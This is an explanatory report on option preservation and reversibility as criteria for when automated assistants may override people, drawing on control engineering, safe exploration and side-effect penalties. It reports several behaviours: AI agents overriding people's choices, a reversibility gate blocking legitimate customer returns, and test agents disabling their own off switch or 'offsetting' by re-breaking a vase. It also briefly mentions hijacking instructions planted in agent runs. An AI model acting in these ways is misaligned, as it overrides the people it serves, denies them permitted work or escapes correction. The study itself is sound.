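# Option preservation as the criterion for when an assistant may intervene

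## When may an assistant override the person it serves?

Option preservation is a proposed criterion under which an automated assistant may override the person it serves only in ways that keep that person's future options open. The assistant could be an autopilot, a household robot or a program that plans and acts on someone's behalf. The proposal borrows from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to act well by trial and error. Whether a machine should ever refuse a person's express order is still an open question. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* and find neither easy answer satisfactory, because such machines exist to do our bidding, but one that always complies may be unsafe and isn't especially useful.

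On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado, according to The Air Current, an aviation news publication. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can pick an airport, fly there and land, switched itself on, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the plane safely near Denver. Neither pilot was incapacitated. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, report the operator's account that the crew left the system engaged because the situation was complex, and stood ready to take back control. On the system Garmin (2023) describes, a pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the yoke.

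Autoland was inspired by a different emergency, a 1999 Learjet crash that killed six people after the crew had failed to answer controllers for nearly four hours. According to The Air Current, the system's safety case assumed a crew that could not fly. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, after an emergency descent Autoland tests whether the pilot responds, and takes over only if there is no input. A pilot who is awake, busy and happy to let the machine fly can presumably fail that test too. So whether Autoland had good enough grounds to take over the King Air is a separate question from whether what it did once in control was acceptable.

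### Intervention, override and option

An *intervention* is any act by which an assistant changes what happens next without a request from the person, from a spoken warning to taking the controls. An *override* is an intervention that replaces or blocks the action the person chose. A warning is therefore an intervention but not an override, since the person can hear it and carry on. (The reverse usage also exists. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), "intervention" means the person stepping in on the AI, which on the definition above is no intervention at all.)

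Doing nothing counts as an action. Otherwise, an assistant that carried off an unconscious person would not be overriding them, because the person had taken no action for it to replace.

An *option* is a future state or goal that the person could still bring about from where they are now. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) treats a goal as the set of states in which it counts as attained, so a goal can be as narrow as being at the clinic or as broad as being somewhere with a doctor. The person doesn't have to want an option for it to count. An assistant with a model of what leads to what can therefore work out which options someone has without guessing which ones they want, and this is much of the criterion's appeal.

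### Two rules under one name

"The assistant may override you only to preserve your options" can mean two things. Under the *limit rule*, the assistant's override must not close the person's options. Under the *trigger rule*, the assistant may override the person only when the person's action would close their own options.

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) make the same division when they study when an AI should overrule a chess player's move. A "gating function" gives the probability that the assistant overrides the player in a given position, and an "override policy" gives the move it plays instead. In those terms, the trigger rule constrains the gating function and the limit rule constrains the override policy, so a designer can adopt either rule or both.

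Fighter aircraft already carry a system with one constraint of each sort. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved an F-16 student who had blacked out in a hard turn. It prompts the pilot first. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs, and hands control back. Its requirements, in fixed order of priority, are "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. "Do no harm" restricts the manoeuvre, which must not endanger the aircraft or pilot. "Do not interfere" restricts the occasion, since the system may activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. None of these requirements is stated in terms of options, though a crash would eliminate all of them.

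Both rules only restrict when the assistant may override someone. Neither gives it a reason to step in, so an assistant that never overrides anybody satisfies both.

### States, actions, policies and values

The exact definition of "close" uses terms from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes may be uncertain. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that nothing earlier matters for what can happen next. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and the model gives the probability of each state that might follow. A *reward* is a number assigned to a step, where higher is better. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. In the chess study, the states are board positions, the actions are legal moves, and the reward at the end of the game is 1 for a win, 0.5 for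 a draw, and 0 for a loss.

A *value function* adds up what is to come. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the total reward that the agent can expect by starting in *s* and following π:

V^π(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. Narayanan and colleagues set γ to 1, which is reasonable for games of limited length where only the result matters. A second function, Q^π(s, a), gives the value of taking action *a* now and following π afterwards. Most of this literature compares the person's action with the assistant's by comparing their Q-values.

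The value of a state depends on who acts from then on. A sharp chess position may be winning for a strong engine but lost for a beginner who has to play it out. Narayanan and colleagues therefore choose their overrides by the value of the position under the human player's own policy, instead of simply recommending the engine's top move.

### The bridge

A small world has five places: Home, Town, Junction, Far Bank and Clinic. Two-way roads connect Home, Town and Junction, each one step from the other two. A bridge leads from Junction to Far Bank and collapses as soon as someone has crossed it, so the walker arrives safely but cannot come back. Another two-way road connects Far Bank and Clinic. Strictly, a state in this world is a place together with the condition of the bridge, because the places the walker can reach from Junction depend on whether the bridge is standing.

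A person at Junction can reach all five places, including Junction. After crossing, she can reach two, Far Bank and Clinic.

Suppose that being at the place she wants is worth 1, and that every step still to go multiplies this by γ = 0.9. From Junction, Clinic is two steps away and so worth 0.81 to someone who wants to get there. If she dawdles for a step first, the figure drops to 0.729. Home is worth 0.9 from Junction, but from Far Bank it is worth 0, and no policy will ever raise it. An act *closes* an option when, afterwards, no policy open to the person reaches it. Dawdling has delayed Clinic and closed nothing. (Outside toy examples almost every act closes something, if only the chance to have spent the hour differently, so a usable rule needs a measure of how much a loss matters.)

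There are four cases, depending on whether the person's act closes off options and whether the assistant's override does. Losses are measured against the options she had before either of them acted.

| Person's act | Override | Example at Junction | Limit rule | Trigger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes options | Closes none | She steps towards the bridge; the assistant holds her back | Permits | Permits |
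| Closes options | Closes options | She steps towards the bridge; the assistant demolishes it | Forbids | Permits |
| Closes none | Closes none | She sets off for Town; the assistant turns her towards Home | Permits | Forbids |
| Closes none | Closes options | She lies unconscious; the assistant carries her across | Forbids | Forbids |

The rules disagree in the middle rows, and each rule looks bad in one of them. Under the trigger rule alone, an assistant that has a proper occasion to act may do anything, including blowing up the bridge and permanently cutting her off from Far Bank and Clinic. Under the limit rule alone, it may override her as often as it likes, provided that each override leaves everything within her reach. An assistant bound by both rules may override her only in the first row.

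If she starts to cross, both rules allow the assistant to hold her back, but neither requires it to. If the assistant holds her back once, she can try again a minute later, and all five places are still open to her. If it holds her back every time, which the trigger rule permits, she can never reach Far Bank or Clinic, and only three places remain open to her. The limit rule permits the single act but forbids the policy of always holding her back, so a designer who adopts this rule has to decide whether it applies to single acts or to policies.

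John Stuart Mill used a bridge for a similar purpose in *On Liberty* (1859) but reached a different conclusion. In his example, a walker doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back. Mill argues that this takes no real freedom from him, because being free means doing what one wants, and the walker doesn't want to fall in the water. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill allows only a warning, unless the walker is a child, delirious, or otherwise unable to reflect. Mill's test is what the person wants. If a walker knows that the bridge will fall behind her and means to live on the far side, Mill would let her cross, while both option rules would still allow the assistant to grab her arm.

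Now the unconscious person. She is lying at Junction, the assistant could carry her over to Clinic, and she will wake up in due course wherever she is. Her options are the places that she could reach on waking. Carrying her across cuts these from five to two, so the limit rule forbids it. Lying still closes nothing, so the trigger rule forbids it as well, and the assistant has to wait beside her. (If she would die without treatment, lying still would itself close options, and the trigger rule would no longer stand in the way.)

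Doctors face this case in practice, and their guidance gives future choices a smaller role than the limit rule does. The UK General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* requires doctors to seek consent from a conscious patient even in an emergency. If the patient is unconscious and doctors cannot find out their wishes, they may give treatment that is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration. If more than one treatment would do, they must choose the one that least restricts the patient's rights and freedoms, "including their future choices". Medical need therefore determines whether doctors act, and preserving options only helps them choose how, whereas under the limit rule it is a veto.

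### Rival criteria

Three other criteria for overriding a person do not involve counting options. Under strict obedience, the assistant never overrides the person. Under a consent criterion, it does so only if the person has agreed. Under an outcome criterion, it does so whenever it expects the result to be better.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model the first of these as a "blindly obedient" robot, which carries out every order. Such an assistant would let the walker cross, though it could still shout a warning. They also describe a case in which hardly anyone would want obedience, where a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

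It can be hard to tell whether someone has consented. The King Air's crew did not ask Autoland to take over, but they noticed that it had and let it continue. The operator calls this a conscious choice, though it is arguable whether they consented or only didn't object. An unconscious walker can't make even that choice, so the assistant must leave her where she is unless she agreed to an intervention beforehand.

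The outcome criterion needs an estimate of what the person wants. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers this from the person's orders and acts on the inference does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided that its model of the person is right. If the model leaves out something she cares about, she may be better off with an obedient robot. At the bridge, the assistant's decision depends entirely on what it thinks she wants. It lets her go if it thinks she is heading for Clinic, and holds her back if it thinks she has forgotten about getting Home. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also raises the question of who has the standing to say what is good for her when the AI's view contradicts her own.

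*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compare outcomes without guessing the person's goal. The system pairs a human pilot with a software copilot in simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft on the moon. For every goal the pilot might have, the copilot compares the Q-values of its own action and the pilot's, assuming an expert acts from then on. It scores +1 if its own action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse, then averages the scores over all the goals. It takes over only when the average is exactly 1, which means that its action is better for every goal the pilot might have.

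The test used by McMahan and colleagues' copilot is close to the trigger rule, since both consider many possible goals, but they give different results at the bridge. Suppose the five places are the possible goals. Holding the walker at Junction is better than letting her cross if her goal is Home, Town or Junction itself, and worse if it is Far Bank or Clinic. The average is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, well short of 1, so the copilot would let her cross. The trigger rule would let it stop her, because losing some options is enough under that rule, even when the step she is taking is the only way to reach the others.

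## Reversibility: keeping a way back

The simplest way to keep options open is never to go anywhere you can't come back from. If a person can still return to where she started, she can still reach everything she could reach at the start, by going back first and setting out again. So an assistant that wants to protect all five places in the bridge world doesn't need to check five things after every step. It only needs to check whether the way back is still there. (This assumes that "where she started" means the full state, with the bridge standing, and it ignores the time she loses on the detour.)

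*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) turned this idea into a mathematical requirement for robots that learn by trial and error. Standard exploration algorithms steer the robot towards whatever it has tried least. The proofs that these algorithms learn efficiently assume *ergodicity*, meaning that from any state some policy eventually reaches any other, so no mistake is final. Most physical machines don't satisfy this assumption, since a model helicopter that has crashed can't put itself back in the air. People learning to fly one seem to understand this without any theory. They lift it barely off the ground, put it down again, and stay low until they have more skill.

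### Getting home with a set probability

In Moldovan and Abbeel's set-up, the robot leaves a home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy π_o. At some random time *T* its operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot reaches s₀, following π_o until *T* and π_r afterwards) ≥ δ

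The probability covers both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about how its world works. The user picks δ between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 is usually unworkable, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that a run of bad luck breaks the robot.

The definition applies to whole policies, and Moldovan and Abbeel argue that it has to. If each trip along a cliff path carries a 10% risk of a fatal fall, a walker has a 90% chance of getting home after one trip but only about a 35% chance after ten. Each trip is the same act in the same place, so no list of safe places or safe acts can capture the difference. A designer who adopts the limit rule therefore has reason to apply it to policies too.

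The robot must also know how to get home. In another of their examples, it is certain that a return route exists but doesn't know which of two routes it is. Moldovan and Abbeel count this as unsafe, so they require a single return policy that works well enough across all the worlds the robot considers possible. The same standard seems right for people, because an option isn't worth much to someone who has no idea how to take it.

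Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. The puzzle consists of a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false conditions, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least one condition in every clause. On the map, the road home passes through one checkpoint per clause, and each checkpoint has three gates, one for each condition, which open only if their conditions are true. The robot considers every assignment equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether a safe policy exists could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

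Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this problem with a stricter test that is easier to compute. They replace all the possible worlds with one average world, then subtract a penalty at each step that grows with the robot's uncertainty about where the step leads. They prove that the resulting score never exceeds the true chance of getting home, so any policy that scores at least δ is δ-safe. The calculation then splits into two manageable problems, finding the best return policy and then finding the most informative exploration policy that keeps the score high enough. However, some safe policies fail the test. In one of their small examples, the method overestimated the risk of getting stuck by a factor of two.

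The test used height data for a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and be unable to get out. Each run lasted 15,000 steps and was scored by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
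|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover that wasn't required to keep a way back promptly got stuck in a crater. A rover with that requirement learned more than twice as much even at the cautious 0.98 setting, and about eleven times as much at 0.70, but at 1.0 it couldn't explore at all. A version that used the average world without the penalty for uncertainty did as badly as the rover with no requirement.

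On Mars, the benefits of caution outweighed the drawbacks because the rover was meant to see as much as possible, and a stuck rover sees very little. But someone who wants to get to one particular place and stay there gains nothing from being able to leave it.

### A safe state as well as a safe return

A way back is of little use if the robot is likely to break while taking it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore sets three conditions for visiting a state. The state must be safe, the robot must be able to reach it through safe states, and it must be able to return through safe states. A state is safe if a measurable quantity, such as the steepness of the ground, stays within a set limit.

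The robot doesn't know in advance which states are safe. It starts from a small patch known to be safe and works outwards, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values at unvisited places and gives each estimate a margin of error. It enters a new state only if even the pessimistic end of the margin is acceptable. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure explores everything the robot can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, and never takes an unsafe step. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) points out that Moldovan and Abbeel had no such guarantee about how much their robot would explore. The 2019 paper also reduces the number of safety checks by checking only the places that matter for the robot's task.

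The 2016 experiment used a smaller piece of the same region of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater in one corner and a steep hill in another. When Turchetta and colleagues dropped the requirement that the rover be able to return, it soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards. When they kept that requirement but dropped the limit on steepness, the rover drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe slope, because its model of movement treated Mars as flat and so counted every place as one it could return from. With all the conditions in force, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. Checking for a way back is only as reliable as the model used for the check, and an assistant's model of a person's life is presumably less accurate than a rover's model of a crater.

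### Aborting when return looks unlikely

Both Mars methods start with a fairly detailed model of how movement works. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, let the robot learn from experience whether it can get back. Their motive was practical. A robot that learns a task by repetition needs somebody to put everything back after each attempt, and it learns nothing while it waits. So they train two policies at once, a *forward policy* that does the task and a *reset policy* that undoes it. The check before each action works like this:

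1. The forward policy proposes an action *a* in the current state *s*.
2. Before the robot moves, the algorithm looks up Q_reset(s, a), the value of the action to the reset policy. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the estimated probability that the robot could still get back.
3. If the value is at or above a threshold, Q_min, the robot performs the action and the forward policy proposes the next one.
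4. If the value is below Q_min, the robot doesn't perform the action. The reset policy takes control and heads back towards the start. This is an *early abort*.
5. If the reset policy fails in a set number of attempts in a row, the algorithm treats the situation as irreversible and calls for a person to reset it by hand.

If we substitute a person for the forward policy and an assistant for the reset policy, the algorithm gives a trigger rule for overriding the person. The assistant takes over only when the person's proposed action endangers the way back. The algorithm gives no limit rule, because it never checks the reset policy's own actions against the threshold.

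In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, Eysenbach and colleagues matched the final performance of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another, where a runner can fall off a cliff, they needed about a tenth as many, and the runner ended up performing much better. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without adding steps.

The estimates of Q_reset are learned, which causes two problems. A single estimate was too unreliable on the puck task, where the robot failed to learn and still needed many resets, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a group of estimates (usually 20) and combine them. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that the algorithm can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing. This is tolerable for a puck in a simulator, but an assistant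 that learned about people this way would have to let some of them get stuck first, at least in training.

### What the rule does at the bridge

After the walker crosses, her chance of getting back to Junction is zero. Any δ or Q_min above zero therefore rules out the crossing, even if the far side has a clinic or a gold mine. If the bridge instead survived one crossing in three, a threshold of 0.9 would still forbid the crossing and a threshold of 0.2 would allow it. The threshold sets how sure the assistant must be that she can return, but doesn't let it weigh her return against what she is crossing for.

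One of Eysenbach and colleagues' grid worlds resembles the bridge. It has two goals with the same reward, and the robot can leave only one of them. The early aborts keep the robot out of the goal it can't leave, and it loses no reward because it can go to the other. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the robot can always return from at least one of the best states available. That assumption fails for the walker who needs Clinic, because she has no reversible substitute.

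### Undo for software agents

The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to edit files, change databases, send messages and make payments. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*, and a developer has to decide which calls the agent may make without asking.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's calls into four classes. They use *idempotent* for calls that change nothing outside the agent, like reading a file. *Reversible* calls have an exact inverse. *Compensable* calls have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable, as when someone cancels a booking and pays a fee. *Irreversible* calls have no reasonable remedy. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds halfway through a task. They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", which means that better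 planning would not let an agent take back an email it has sent.

The algorithm finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction and has no exact inverse. It goes back to just before that step, undoes or compensates for what followed, and plans again from there. In simulated tasks such as planning an event, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for starting again from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. But it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. Reversibility here protects the user's ability to change their mind later, which is quite close to an option in the sense used in this report.

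In practice, the usual safeguard is to ask the user before acting. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets tools include hints about whether they only read data and whether their changes are destructive. The program running the agent can then ask the user to confirm a destructive call, and by default the standard treats a tool without hints as destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The hints aren't guarantees, though, because a dishonest provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

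*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examined 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. On those figures, an agent that needed approval before every irreversible step would rarely have to ask. However, Anthropic's own model labelled the calls and judged them one at a time, and nearly half came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

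*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers the most detailed scheme of this kind, with five classes and a default policy for each.

| Class | When it applies | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
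| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nothing can recall or make up for | Never act alone |

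An unrecognised call counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, of which 333 are R0, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 are R4. So more than half of the tools that affect the outside world are irreversible by this standard. Anthropic's 0.8% is consistent with this because it counts calls rather than tools and uses a looser definition, but the registry's counts suggest that the low figure depends on what agents currently do.

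The labels are unreliable. Sufi re-reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI-suggested ratings and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change, and others were about who could carry out the recovery. The MCP hints and the registry gave different classes for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared.

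Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their system would have stopped to ask. Some of the runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In the 29 runs where the hijacking worked and they could trace it to a particular action, their system would have asked before that action every time, while a crude rule that mostly separates reading from writing would have asked in 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the two would have asked almost equally often, 1,904 times for their system and 1,895 for the crude rule. However, all 11 extra catches came from treating web page requests as a possible leak of private data. Their system's finer grading of what an agent can undo didn't reduce the number of interruptions.

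The most useful part of the work is probably its experiments on whether undo works. This depended heavily on what had happened since the agent acted. Restoring a saved copy of a file worked perfectly if nobody had touched the file after the agent's edit. If a colleague had meanwhile changed a different paragraph, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A merge procedure that compared the versions kept the colleague's change, and it left the file alone when both edits fell on the same line. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

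Recovery also depended on details that no general label captures. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control system, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich text editor.

The database case is a problem for equating safety with reversibility, because the agent restored the exact starting state and the restoration itself did the damage. When other people are also acting, the starting state may be the wrong baseline, so how to choose the baseline is a separate question.

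Many agents can't undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes rollback as their rarest capability, and finds that the ability to undo effects on the outside world is rarer still. One sensible response is to show users what can't be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system whose undo window shows which steps it would reverse and marks the ones it can't, so that users don't get a false sense of security.

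A stricter response is to refuse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed call, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. The paper tests the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task performance improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, the four weaker models did better and the two strongest did worse. At the shop, five of the six did worse. The gate there most often blocked the call that returns delivered goods, which customers can have good reasons to request.

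Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version of the gate that recognised only exact inverses. The airline tools had none on record, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it improved performance about as much as the full gate did (by 0.087, compared with 0.080). Perhaps weak agents do better when something stops them from acting.

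### Small losses and large ones

The return rule has only two outcomes, so it treats small and large permanent changes alike. Eysenbach and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, which counts every manual reset as equally bad, although it is worse for a robot to break a wine glass than to push a block off the table. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but somebody would have to set those penalties.

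Someone also has to decide what counts as being back, because no one returns to exactly the same state. Time has passed, and there may be small changes, such as a new scuff on the floor. Eysenbach and colleagues count a simulated runner as reset if it is upright and close enough to its starting position. Waghmare and Sufi leave some of Git's internal records out of their comparison. Both choices are reasonable, but they depend on a view about which differences matter, which the rule doesn't specify. Turchetta and colleagues likewise had to add their limit on steepness separately, because a requirement to keep a way back treats a dangerous place the same as a pleasant one if both have an exit. An assistant that should stop someone from losing a clinic, but not from scuffing the floor, needs at least a measure of how much each act puts out of reach.

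## Measuring lost options, and against what

Most of the work on such a measure dates from 2018 to 2021, and it began with a different problem: robots that do their job and wreck something on the way. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room also wants the vase in its path to survive, but can't list everything else the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging the robot for the future possibilities it puts out of reach. At each step the robot receives

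reward for the task − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the *baseline*, the state to compare it with. The measure d gives the size of the loss, and the designer picks β to set how heavily the loss counts.

A big enough reward can outweigh this penalty, but a strict return rule never allows that trade-off. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and under a penalty it can do so if the omelette is worth enough, but it should not break the vase just to save a few seconds.

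### What counts as a loss

The simplest measures start from *reachability*:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y under policy π, E is the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If no policy ever reaches y from x, the reachability R is 0. When γᵣ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever reaching y under the best policy.

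*Unreachability* applies this to the baseline alone:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

This is the return rule of the previous section turned into a number. *Relative reachability* looks at every state instead:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state z in S. For each state, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the current state. The "max" sets gains to zero, so the result is the average loss of reachability across all states.

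Take the bridge world with Home as the starting state and baseline, and γᵣ = 1. From Home, the walker can reach all five places. After crossing, she can reach only Far Bank and Clinic, so she has lost Home, Town and Junction, and relative reachability has fallen by (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6. Now suppose that there is a ford by which she can wade back to Junction, but the collapsing bridge sends a flood over both roads into Home. Home is the only place she has lost, so the fall is 0.2. The unreachability of Home is 1 in both cases, because either way she can't get back there. (With γᵣ = 0.9, the original crossing costs 0.56, and merely walking from Home to Junction costs 0.02, because Home is now a step away.)

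These figures count only places, not the condition of the bridge. When the bridge's condition is included, the ford world has seven states and the crossing loses three of them, so the fall is 0.43 rather than 0.2. The result depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states, which the formula doesn't specify.

The penalty under undiscounted relative reachability also doesn't grow in proportion to the damage. In an example with two vases, Krakovna and colleagues show that breaking one incurs a penalty of 0.5, because that vase was intact in half of the four possible states. The same arithmetic gives 0.75 for breaking two vases, 0.875 for three, and just under 1 for a hundred. So the hundredth vase adds almost nothing to the penalty, and any permanent yes-or-no change, including a scuff on the floor, can incur 0.5 by itself.

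Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their worry was that a designer might give the agent the wrong reward, notice, and correct it, only to find that the agent had already broken whatever the corrected task needed. In *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. The agent isn't asked to achieve them, but it loses reward if its actions change how well it could. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

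PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of the action for auxiliary goal *i*, assuming that the agent pursues that goal as well as possible afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The full reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task, and λ serves the same purpose as β. SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), and dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary goals.

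Suppose the walker is at Junction and there are five auxiliary goals, one for reaching each place, with a discount of 0.9 per step. These are their values just after she has either waited or crossed:

| Auxiliary goal | After waiting | After crossing | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Town | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Junction | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Far Bank | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
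| Clinic | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total | 4.51 | 1.90 | 2.99 |

The scaled penalty is 2.99/4.51, or about 0.66. A little of it comes from Far Bank and Clinic, which are nearer after crossing. Relative reachability would ignore those gains, but AUP counts changes in both directions, for a reason related to off switches.

### Sushi, vases and three baselines

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves along the belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly with or without stepping on the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt.

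With the starting state as the baseline, agents trained on relative reachability or attainable utility took the person's sushi away, which is called *interference*. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can reach any state that contains it, and these measures count that as a loss no matter who caused it. Agents trained on unreachability left the sushi alone, but only because the penalty was the same on either route. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state was always out of reach and the penalty stayed at its maximum.

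The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has nothing to prevent, and every measure came close to the best possible score. The baseline caused problems in a second world, where a vase travels along a belt and breaks at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the agent may keep being penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Several of the agents collected their points and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this because it counts only losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it carries no penalty.

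The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for its latest step only. The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the step when it does so, because the rescued vase is part of the baseline from then on. With this baseline, every measure passed both the vase test and the sushi test.

It can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. A *rollout* fixes this by simulating doing nothing from both the actual and baseline states for some time and comparing the two futures. This requires a model of the world accurate enough to predict those futures.

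The experiments also tested whether the measures penalized a large loss of options more than a small one. An agent had to push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner where the agent could never retrieve it. Both pushes make the starting state unreachable, so the unreachability measure penalized them equally, and the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent avoided the corner under all three baselines.

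These are probably close to the best results the penalties could produce, because Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each penalty in each world. They tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the highest score on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had that measure could train the agent on it directly and would not need a penalty.

### Why gains have to count

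Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five small worlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person walking back and forth, disable its own off switch, rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. They started with full AUP, which used the stepwise baseline, counted changes in both directions and simulated nine steps ahead. They then changed one design choice at a time. "Pass" means the best available outcome.

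| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
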